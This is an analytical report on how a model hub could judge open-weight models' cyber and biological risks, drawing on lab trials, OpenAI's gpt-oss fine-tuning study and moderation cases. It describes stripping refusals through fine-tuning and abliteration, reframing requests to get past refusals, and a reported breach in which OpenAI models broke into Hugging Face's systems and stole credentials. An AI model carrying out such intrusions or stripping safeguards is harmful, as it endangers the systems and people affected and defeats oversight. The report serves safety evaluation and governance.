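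The primary endpoint, the result the researchers had committed in advance to judge the trial by, was finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) finished all three. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on individual tasks. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, with 69% of the model group succeeding compared with 55% of the internet group.

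There were signs of a smaller benefit. The model group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, they chose to pool all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their chances. An increase of more than 2.62 times is unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

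The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, which helped run it. LAB-Bench cost more, but a judge can reuse it on the next model for almost nothing. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A developer won't wait for a trial this long before publishing a model on a hub.

The trial also left out much of what a real attempt would involve. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks instead of as one continuous project. All of them were novices. A trial with trained biologists would be harder to recruit for and would need stricter oversight, and none seems to have been published.

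### Why a high score and a failed trial can both be true

A model that outscores virologists on the VCT might still not help a beginner make a virus, for several reasons that have different implications for whoever judges the model.

The trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. One or two lucky participants could swing the result, as Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

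The participants may also have used the models badly. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture, though the models could have analyzed photos of their cells or equipment. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so a lack of practice with chatbots can't be the whole explanation.

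Another possibility is that the advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them. An expert would probably have caught such mistakes, but a novice who didn't know what a good answer looked like could lose days because of them.

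Newer models change some of these obstacles and not others. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice on the same problems, including the right fragments and method. A repeat of the trial might show much more uplift if bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, but would probably show a similar result if the main obstacle was participants' poor manual skill. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so a judge today has high scores from new models but a laboratory result only from old ones.

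### The dispute over serious help

Some biosecurity researchers think AI models became capable enough to increase the risk of biological weapons some time ago. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged their guidance accurate. If Brent and McKelvey are right, people have had some of this capability on their own machines since 2024, and a pre-hosting check can only limit how much more they get.

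Their argument rests on the claim that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than most assessments assume. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed for a bomb. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) similarly argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' trial gives the claim some support. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

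The sceptics reply that getting accurate instructions was never the hard part. Olvera notes that published protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by Hindustan Times, says that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues can't settle this because they show only what the models wrote, not what a reader could do with it.

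People also disagree about what to compare the models with. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said a chatbot he tested for its developer described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and volunteered steps he hadn't thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered that such outputs reflect public information and don't enable real harm. Jasper Götting of SecureBio argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting everything put together in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Zhang and colleagues' results support Götting's argument, at least for work on a computer, since their novices without models could search the internet freely and still did badly.

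Expert opinion can't reliably settle the disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. On average, they predicted 27% success with models and 12% without, which was too high for both groups and badly wrong about the difference between them. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk afterwards. More recently, concern has grown again. Jason Hausenloy, a co-author of Zhang and colleagues' study, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that he expects AI in biology to cause alarm like that over Mythos within a year.

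Current evidence clearly shows that models help novices a lot with written and computer-based biology. No one has shown that models enable a novice to make a virus, and the one large trial makes a very big effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. People with some training may well be the ones a hub should worry about most, since they could spot bad advice and already have the practical skills, but they are also the group with the least evidence.

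METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. It accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. A hub therefore has to decide whether to host a model before the best evidence exists.

The dispute matters less for most uploads. If a new model is no better at biology than open-weight models already in circulation, it adds little risk whichever side is right. The hub needs a view on the dispute only when a model is clearly better than those models. It could then reasonably hold back the weights for a while and ask experts to review the long tasks, even though their review couldn't prove the model dangerous.

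### Who has the knowledge

Most of the people who can do this work are in a few organisations. SecureBio developed the VCT and ABC-Bench, contributed to Zhang and colleagues' study and reanalysed the laboratory trial with RAND. Active Site has run the only large trial. RAND's *Canary* describes a philanthropically funded project by RAND and METR to evaluate models before release. Los Alamos, a defence laboratory, has run a small trial with its own staff and facilities. The Irish Times reports that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are expanding their biological testing.

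The field is so small that a second opinion is hard to get. Jia and colleagues, who call the tacit knowledge barrier a myth, are also SecureBio scientists, so a hub that relied on SecureBio alone would get both the test and its interpretation from one side of the debate over tacit knowledge. This doesn't make SecureBio's tests unsound, especially since software grades most of them.

More money might not enlarge the field quickly. METR says the main obstacle to more trials is finding good people, especially to run operations. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, but Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* describes its purpose as detecting threats and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The lab may compete for the same specialists.

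A hub without a biologist could run public benchmarks and find out whether a model answers sensitive questions, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but the hub couldn't tell whether the answers would work.

### What stays secret

Secrecy limits even well-qualified judges. Some of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used are private, which is probably right for hazardous questions and also stops developers from training on them. But the hub has to trust a score on a test it can't read, and a developer whose model fails can't challenge the questions. A judge that tries malicious fine-tuning in biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, also has to keep dangerous training data secret.

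Some relevant knowledge is classified, including parts of what governments learned from past weapons programmes and much of what their intelligence agencies know about groups that want such weapons now. Little is public about how this affects model testing, but some of the consequences are easy to work out. A virologist without a security clearance can check a model's answer against published science. If the answer goes further than that, the virologist may be unable to say whether a state programme once found that the method worked. They also could not know whether a particular group already has a laboratory and a strain and lacks only the step that the model explains.

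Someone with a clearance and the right access might be able to judge both, but couldn't explain the judgment to the hub. The hub would get a yes or a no, perhaps with a warning not to discuss it, and would have to decide how far to trust the government that gave it. An uploader in another country might not trust that government at all.

Most of the work of judging biological capability doesn't require a security clearance. Researchers have published nearly all the evidence on what models can do in biology, although Hong and colleagues first got approval from an advisory board that included national security experts. A hub could rely on open tests for most models and ask a cleared reviewer only about the rare model that does much better than anything already available.

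## Developers' reports on their own models

The cheapest option for a hub is to let the developer test its own model and rely on the developer's report. The hub would need a few people who can read the report critically, but no cyber range, biologists or large computers. The weights would stay with the developer until release, so testing wouldn't create another place they could leak from. It also needn't add much delay, because the developer can run most of the tests while finishing the model.

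### What the developer knows and what it gains

A developer knows what data it trained the model on, so it can often tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the test questions. It has intermediate versions of the model, including some from before the model learned to refuse requests, and internal test results that it may never publish. It also has the software and staff that produced the model, so it is probably better able than anyone else to make the model more dangerous.

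Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe an experiment that only the developer could have run. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but not when it trained o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose weights it hasn't released. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, so the cut seems to have achieved little.

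The developer also has the most to gain from a favourable verdict, because publication brings users, reputation and investment. According to CAISI, the Chinese developer Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion in mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Investors are presumably paying for what they expect of its future models, so a hub's refusal to host one could cost the company a great deal.

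This isn't evidence that anyone at Z.ai has distorted a result. An honest report can still be biased, for example if a team with a release date to meet stops testing early and truthfully says it found little danger.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the strongest example of a developer checking an open-weight model before release. Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models OpenAI released in 2025.

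They first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards chosen behaviour, in this case complying with unsafe requests. The model soon refused almost none of them, and its score on a general science test stayed about the same.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, because the company had found that browsing raises scores on biology tests. It used public question sets, internal biology data and the browsing data used for its Deep Research product. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3, a stronger closed model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot the errors.

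They used o3 as a yardstick because OpenAI had judged it to be below "High" capability. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open-weight rivals |
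|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point better than o3 | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better than the rivals |

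The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on the long answers but scored below it on ProtocolQA. On four further tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what people could already download. The fine-tuned model's true lead was probably smaller than its lead on these tests, because the researchers didn't give the rival models the same malicious fine-tuning.

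The extra training did little to improve the model's performance on cyber tests. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, then tested it on professional-level puzzles and five small cyber ranges. Its improvement on the puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. They tried several other methods, such as having the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless it got hints.

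Wallace and colleagues also estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone using their own machines to search open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden in a live network.

They give plausible reasons for the small effect. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. 74% of the time, it didn't try to browse. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches. A few hundred hacking puzzles are unlikely to fix these general weaknesses.

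The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-prepared attacker might therefore get more out of the model.

### What the outside reviewers could change

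OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before running the final experiments. METR (2025) received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. METR could recommend changes to the elicitation and the tests if OpenAI could make them within 14 business days. It didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

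METR made 17 recommendations and called six urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table shows eight, perhaps because METR counts one as only partly done. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance, added the training on faulty protocols, and specified the attacker's assumed resources. It also published results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed, and showed how scores changed with more computing time.

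OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six on additional evaluations. It did not adopt the one suggested mitigation, and it did not fully meet two of the three requests for other information. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining, some of which may have been good.

The most important request that OpenAI didn't fully meet was for clear criteria for calling a model High. The study's reassurance depends heavily on o3 being below that threshold, and METR describes o3 as close to it. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but not what they were or how it had chosen them. A hub reading the study would therefore have to trust OpenAI that o3 is below the High threshold.

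The reviewers also faced limits on what they could publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says its conclusions didn't change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

Even so, the study is good evidence that gpt-oss added little risk when OpenAI released it. The comparison with other open-weight models doesn't depend on OpenAI's secret threshold, and outsiders can download those models and repeat the comparison.

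### How the finding has aged

The conclusion about gpt-oss probably holds even more strongly now, because people can download much stronger models. But the cyber results are a poor guide to new models. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 has finished the cyber range The Last Ones once. That range differs from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the best open-weight models can now sometimes sustain a long attack, which gpt-oss could not.

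This could change what malicious fine-tuning achieves. If general weaknesses held gpt-oss back, training a more competent model on hacking might make a bigger difference. But it might make no difference if the developer has already trained the model heavily on similar tasks. Nobody can tell which from the 2025 result, so each developer has to run the experiment again.

The o3 baseline is also outdated. A developer whose new model is clearly better than o3 can't argue that it is safe because o3 was. Comparing it with newer open-weight models avoids this problem but lets risk build up over many releases, as Wallace and colleagues warn. They also expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High capability.

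### Few developers test this way

Most developers do much less than OpenAI did. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches to address them. Only one of the 37 families had been tested using all four approaches, and most had been tested using none.

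*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that testing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning is uncommon, citing this review among other work. Some developers may test privately without publishing the results, but that would not help a hub that relies on reports.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows how much a developer can leave out. CAISI compared Z.ai's published results with its own measurements.

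| Subject | Z.ai's published results | CAISI's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and general capability | Strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks; capability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the strongest open model for coding, but well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test |
| Cyber capability | None | Probably the highest of any open-weight model at release; 21% of ExploitBench milestones, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 |
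| Resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions | None | Withstood all public attacks tested; weaker than US closed models against tailored ones |
| Safeguards | None | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten exploit-development tasks |

Z.ai's individual figures seem to have been accurate, since CAISI reproduced two of them. The disagreement came from the choice of tests. In CAISI's private test, which Z.ai could not have trained on, a model has to rewrite software tools in another programming language. A developer can therefore report every number correctly and still give readers the wrong impression.

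Z.ai made its model look better than it was, as a company advertising a product would. A developer writing a safety report has the opposite incentive, and could just as easily choose tests on which its model looks weak. A more serious problem for a hub is that Z.ai published no results on cyber capability for what was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then.

Refusal rates can mislead too, because they can vary with how requests are framed, and a developer could publish whichever rate it preferred. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI found that the model refused most cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. Both findings can be right, because a model may refuse to help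 "attack a hospital" but write the same exploit when the request is presented as a technical exercise.

Z.ai has since endorsed a much stricter approach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which its staff wrote with the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. It also recommends comparing a model with existing tools and retesting it after any material change to its data, training, design or release. Tse and colleagues describe a staged release of GLM-5.3 in which vetted security partners examined the model first, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is again a developer's account of its own conduct, but it gives a hub something specific to ask for next time.

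### What model cards contain

Hubs could require developers to report safety results in model cards, the documentation pages that already accompany models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

Of these models, 498 had a card and 376 had fields dealing specifically with safety. But the researchers mostly counted keywords, finding words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the documentation of 256 models and words about information security in the documentation of 288. A general warning can contain such words, so these counts don't show how many models developers had tested for those risks. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often say only that a model may produce harmful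 content, without explaining how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail.

A model's popularity barely predicted how much safety and governance information its card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many more of the keywords than Alibaba's Qwen team. A hub therefore can't assume that heavy use will push developers to document their models properly. It would have to require the information and hold back models without it. The sample covers only the most popular models, and cards for the millions of others are probably worse on average.

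### What a hub could verify

A hub could check quite a lot in a good report without repeating the dangerous tests:

- The digital fingerprint of the tested files should match the upload. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they say had similar capabilities to the final one. A hub could accept this, but should ask what changed and for some results from the final files.
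- The report should cover both cyber and biology. Anyone at the hub could have noticed that GLM-5.2 had no cyber results.
- It should give scores with refusals intact and with refusals removed. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long biology answers only because it refused to give any.
- The developer should say what attacker it imitated, how much it spent on fine-tuning, how many attempts the model had and whether scores were still rising when the tests stopped.
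- The comparison should include the strongest open-weight models available. The hub is well placed to check this, since it hosts many of them.
- The safety report should fit the developer's advertising. A company that tells customers its model codes almost as well as the best closed models needs to explain a very low score on exploit development.
- If outsiders reviewed the work, the hub can ask them what they saw, what they recommended and whether the developer could edit their account.

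The hub could also ask for complete transcripts and read a sample. This would expose crude errors, such as runs that failed because the software crashed.

It would be much harder to tell whether the developer had made a serious effort to test the model, or had left out runs with unfavorable results. One partial remedy, suggested by METR, is for developers to share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. The developer then couldn't change a threshold after seeing the score, though it could still test the model too weakly for the score to reach that threshold.

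How much a developer's bias matters depends on the model. If a new model is well below what people can already download, even a rather biased report is unlikely to hide a serious new danger. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend simple evaluations for models far behind the best closed ones, and third-party audits for any that surpass them. For a model that might be the most capable yet released with open weights, the hub should want someone other than the developer to repeat at least the most important tests.

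### Derivative models

A hub can't rely on developers' reports for most derivative models, because their uploaders have run no tests. Someone who compresses a model to fit on a laptop, or trains it for an evening on their own examples, can't repeat a study that assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. If the hub required a report, many honest uploaders would have to copy the original developer's or stop uploading, and someone who wanted to spread a dangerous model could make up a report.

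The developer's report on the original model may not describe the derivative at all. In a pilot study of how models respond to terrorist misuse, researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models. Uploaders also sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

A developer's report is more useful for judging derivatives if it includes tests of malicious fine-tuning. An uncensored copy of gpt-oss should be no more dangerous than the version that Wallace and colleagues made, because they removed the refusals and then kept training. But this holds only if the copy's maker had no more resources than the study assumed. One case outside the study's scope, which METR gives as an example, is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to train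 further. If the developer published no such tests, as with GLM-5.2, there are no results to apply to the model's derivatives.

The hub also has to know which original a derivative came from. Uploaders often omit this information or get it wrong, and some models derive from several originals. Others were trained on text that another model generated, which Chae and colleagues say developers rarely disclose in any standard way.

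Casper and colleagues point out that properly testing every derivative isn't a realistic alternative, because fine-tuning thousands of models to find their worst behaviour takes too much computing power. A hub could let uploaders say so if they have run no tests, but it would then have to work out which of their changes matter.

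## The hub's own trust-and-safety staff

Hugging Face already employs trust-and-safety staff, who decide which models break its rules. They would be the obvious candidates if the hub wanted to judge risk itself, since they know the site and can already remove models. But they mostly act after a model is public, and nothing suggests that they test what it can do.

### How Hugging Face moderates models

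Hugging Face launched its hub without a content policy. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, let the company remove anything at its discretion but gave uploaders little idea of what it would remove, according to Gorwa and Veale. In August 2022, after the dispute over GPT-4chan, the company set rules for comments and discussions but only asked for feedback on how to treat models. It brought models under a common list of restricted content in June 2023.

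Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the policy's rules on hacking, which ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Read literally, the second ban could cover any model good enough at programming to write malware on request. Hugging Face clearly doesn't read it that way, so its staff have to decide what an uploader designed a model to do.

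The company has also reserved the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, in a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*. It could therefore probably refuse to host a model because of its measured capabilities without rewriting the policy.

Staff rely heavily on users to report problems. Reporting a model opens a public discussion on its page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This works well for a broken file or a licence dispute, but explaining in public why a model is dangerous also advertises it. Users can instead write privately to the safety team. After one such report, the staff member no-mad told the owner of a demo in *Illegal or restricted content* that its gallery broke the rules, and offered to reinstate it once the owner had cleaned it up. Staff can also delete a model or suspend an account,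 and users can appeal.

Gating, a milder measure, requires people to accept conditions before they can download a model. It does little to prevent misuse if the uploader decides who gets access, because someone who publishes a model for attackers has no reason to turn them away.

Hugging Face also scans files for malicious code. An outside security company, Protect AI, supplies some of this scanning, and people can see the results before downloading, according to a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scans are useful because some model files, especially in the Pickle format, can run code on the computer that opens them. But Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating the scans as a guarantee of safety. The scans also look only for code hidden in the files, so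 a model that can write effective ransomware would pass if its files were clean.

### The size and skills of the team

Hugging Face doesn't appear to publish the size of its trust-and-safety team. Its *Trust and Safety* page on the hub listed three members in April 2025 and held a dataset for a bot that scans for abuse. A similar page for security, *hf-security*, listed six members a year later. Neither page is an official headcount, and people from other teams may well help. The whole company had 655 employees in January 2026, according to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies.

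Hugging Face (2024) said that its policy work draws on its legal team, its ethics researchers and its engineers, including some who work on evaluations. So the company presumably has people who can run a benchmark properly, but there is no public sign that it employs virologists or people who build cyber ranges.

The team's experience is probably mostly with other kinds of harm, because outside pressure on Hugging Face has mainly concerned sexual images. After eSafety raised concerns about "nudify" models, the company began requiring uploaders to reduce the risk that people would use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The requirement doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2026 the European Commission said it was examining AI Forensics' findings on sexual deepfakes (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated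 sexual abuse content*).

### What the company tells its critics

Hugging Face has long said that moderating models is difficult. It wrote in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that the risks of AI systems require "in-depth analysis" to foresee possible harms. It also wanted users and uploaders to settle conflicts themselves where possible, with staff "intervening only when necessary". Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* adds that the company examines potential harm case by case and asks uploaders to respond to reports themselves.

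An uploader may not want to cooperate, though. In July 2025 journalists asked Hugging Face about models made for deepfake pornography of celebrities, one of which had been up for almost five months. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, replied that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they found. She didn't say whether the company searched for such models proactively. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that staff removed some of the models, but not all, after the journalists sent links.

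A year later, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter in which Senator Maggie Hassan asked what review Hugging Face applied before image-editing demos went public. According to the letter, Hugging Face had reportedly responded to earlier criticism by acknowledging a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, and by saying that it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

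The hub could test each demo once instead of watching everything people do with it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds demos that can produce sexual images of people without their consent. Hub staff could run a test like this because a single output is enough to show the capability. Tests of cyber and biological capability are rarely that simple.

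### Other hubs

Civitai has enforced a rule on a much larger scale. It deleted at least 50,000 models that imitate real people after changing its policy on them in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Staff could presumably identify most of these from their names, descriptions and sample images. Users then uploaded about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, so Civitai's strict rule partly moved the problem to another hub.

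GitHub has more detailed rules than Hugging Face on content that both attackers and defenders use. According to GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits*, it tries to make restrictions on such content temporary, offers appeals, and recommends that owners describe any potentially harmful material. For AI tools that make sexual or extremist content, it considers the project's context, including how the project is configured and marketed, according to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. These are sensible ways to work out what a project is for, but GitHub couldn't use them to measure how well a model can find flaws in a browser.

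### Uncensored models in 2026

The number of uncensored models on Hugging Face has grown quickly. Stokel-Walker put it at more than 6,500 in July 2026. According to a second-hand report by Puresource News, the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE counted over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. One reason for the growth is that the free tool Heretic can remove a model's refusals in minutes with two lines of code.

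A small team could read the pages of all these models. At ten minutes each, 6,500 pages would take about 1,100 hours, or nine weeks for three people working full time. But the hub gains about 2,500 repositories a day, and reading every new page at the same pace would take more than 50 people, so software would have to pick out the suspicious ones.

In October, Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site.

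| Model | How the uploader presented it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 derivative | Abliterated "for offensive cyber" | Removed in October |
| GLM-5.3 derivative from the same uploader | Abliterated; refuses 7.5% of harmful requests | Available to people who accept conditions |
| Kimi K3.1 derivative from the same uploader | "Unrestricted" | Still advertised |
| GLM-5.3 derivative from another uploader | "Built for offensive cybersecurity"; supposedly tested on writing ransomware | Available |

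The two GLM-5.3 derivatives from the same uploader both have their refusals removed. The clearest public difference between them is that the uploader advertised one for attacks. If staff had measured capability, they would probably have found the two about equally dangerous. They would also have had to ask why the original was acceptable, since Fasano and colleagues had found that it could build complete exploits.

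The other uploader's model complicates this explanation, because its page advertises offensive use just as openly. Staff may not have seen it, or may have had a reason to treat it differently. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and left others. In the deepfake case, too, some models came down after someone pointed them out, while similar ones stayed up. This looks more like a small team reacting to reports than one acting on a considered view of which models are dangerous.

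Gorwa and Veale explain why staff would work this way. They distinguish three things moderators could judge: what an uploader intends, what people have already done with a model, and what people could do with it. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intent is the easiest to judge because it is often in the title or description. To judge actual or potential misuse, a hub needs people who can monitor events outside the site, foresee harms or weigh evidence about a system's effects. A pre-hosting check can't rely on past misuse, because nobody outside has used the model yet. It also can't rely only on stated intent, because an uploader can delete a word like "offensive" from the title or description.

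Judging intent still does some good. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing models without them to everyone is a different matter. Removing a model marketed for attacks makes getting one less convenient for people who wouldn't know how to remove safeguards, though it hardly affects anyone skilled enough to run Heretic on the original model.

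A hub that banned all uncensored models would not need to judge intent, but it would also lose models with legitimate uses. Security researchers, for example, sometimes need a model that will discuss attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says uncensoring merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the question. A hub that measured capability could at least focus on the few uncensored models strong enough to pose a serious risk.

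### The July 2026 breach

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 breach showed that its staff have considerable technical skill, though mainly in security. OpenAI's models entered its systems through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. The models then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

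Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort security alerts. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This let them reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff also called in outside forensic specialists.

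Some of this would be useful in a pre-hosting check. The staff ran GLM-5.2, a very large model, on their own servers after commercial models' safeguards blocked logs containing real attack code. They could use similar agents to search the records of a cyber test for cheating or attempts to escape. They also know from experience why defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse to handle an exploit, although they wrote that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

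Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is a different job, though, because an evaluator has to work out what the model could do without the record of an attack that the investigators had. Hugging Face's staff couldn't even tell from their logs which model had attacked them. They found out when OpenAI published it, five days after they had disclosed the attack, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*.

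The breach is also a reason to be cautious about running the most dangerous tests at a hub, because a hub that stored unreleased weights, working exploits and maliciously fine-tuned models would be a much more attractive target. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had altered public models, and it has since closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened its controls. It also improved its alerting, so a serious alert now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

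### Arguments for in-house review

Staff at a hub can act faster than anyone outside it. They could hold a model back as soon as someone uploads it, without first sending terabytes of weights to another organisation. If they found a problem, they could keep the model private and check the uploader's other models the same day, whereas an outside judge would have to persuade the hub to take those steps.

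The hub also knows more about uploads than an outsider does, because it can look at an account's history, earlier complaints and sudden jumps in downloads. In October, anyone who opened the uploader's account would have found the other uncensored models immediately. Staff could also compare new weights with the originals the hub already stores, which should expose many undeclared derivatives. Heavily retrained models and mixtures of several originals would be harder to trace.

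Speed and access help most when staff can decide a case with a simple rule. They help much less when staff need to know whether a model's answer about growing a virus would work, or whether a model that failed on a cyber range would succeed with more tokens. Hugging Face could hire specialists, but they are scarce, and it would have to compete for them with leading developers and governments.

### A business built on hosting

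A hub has a commercial reason to be lenient. Developers publish on Hugging Face because it has so many users, and users come because it has the models they want. The most capable new open-weight model is the one the hub's staff are most likely to need to refuse, but losing it to a competitor would hurt the hub more than losing most others.

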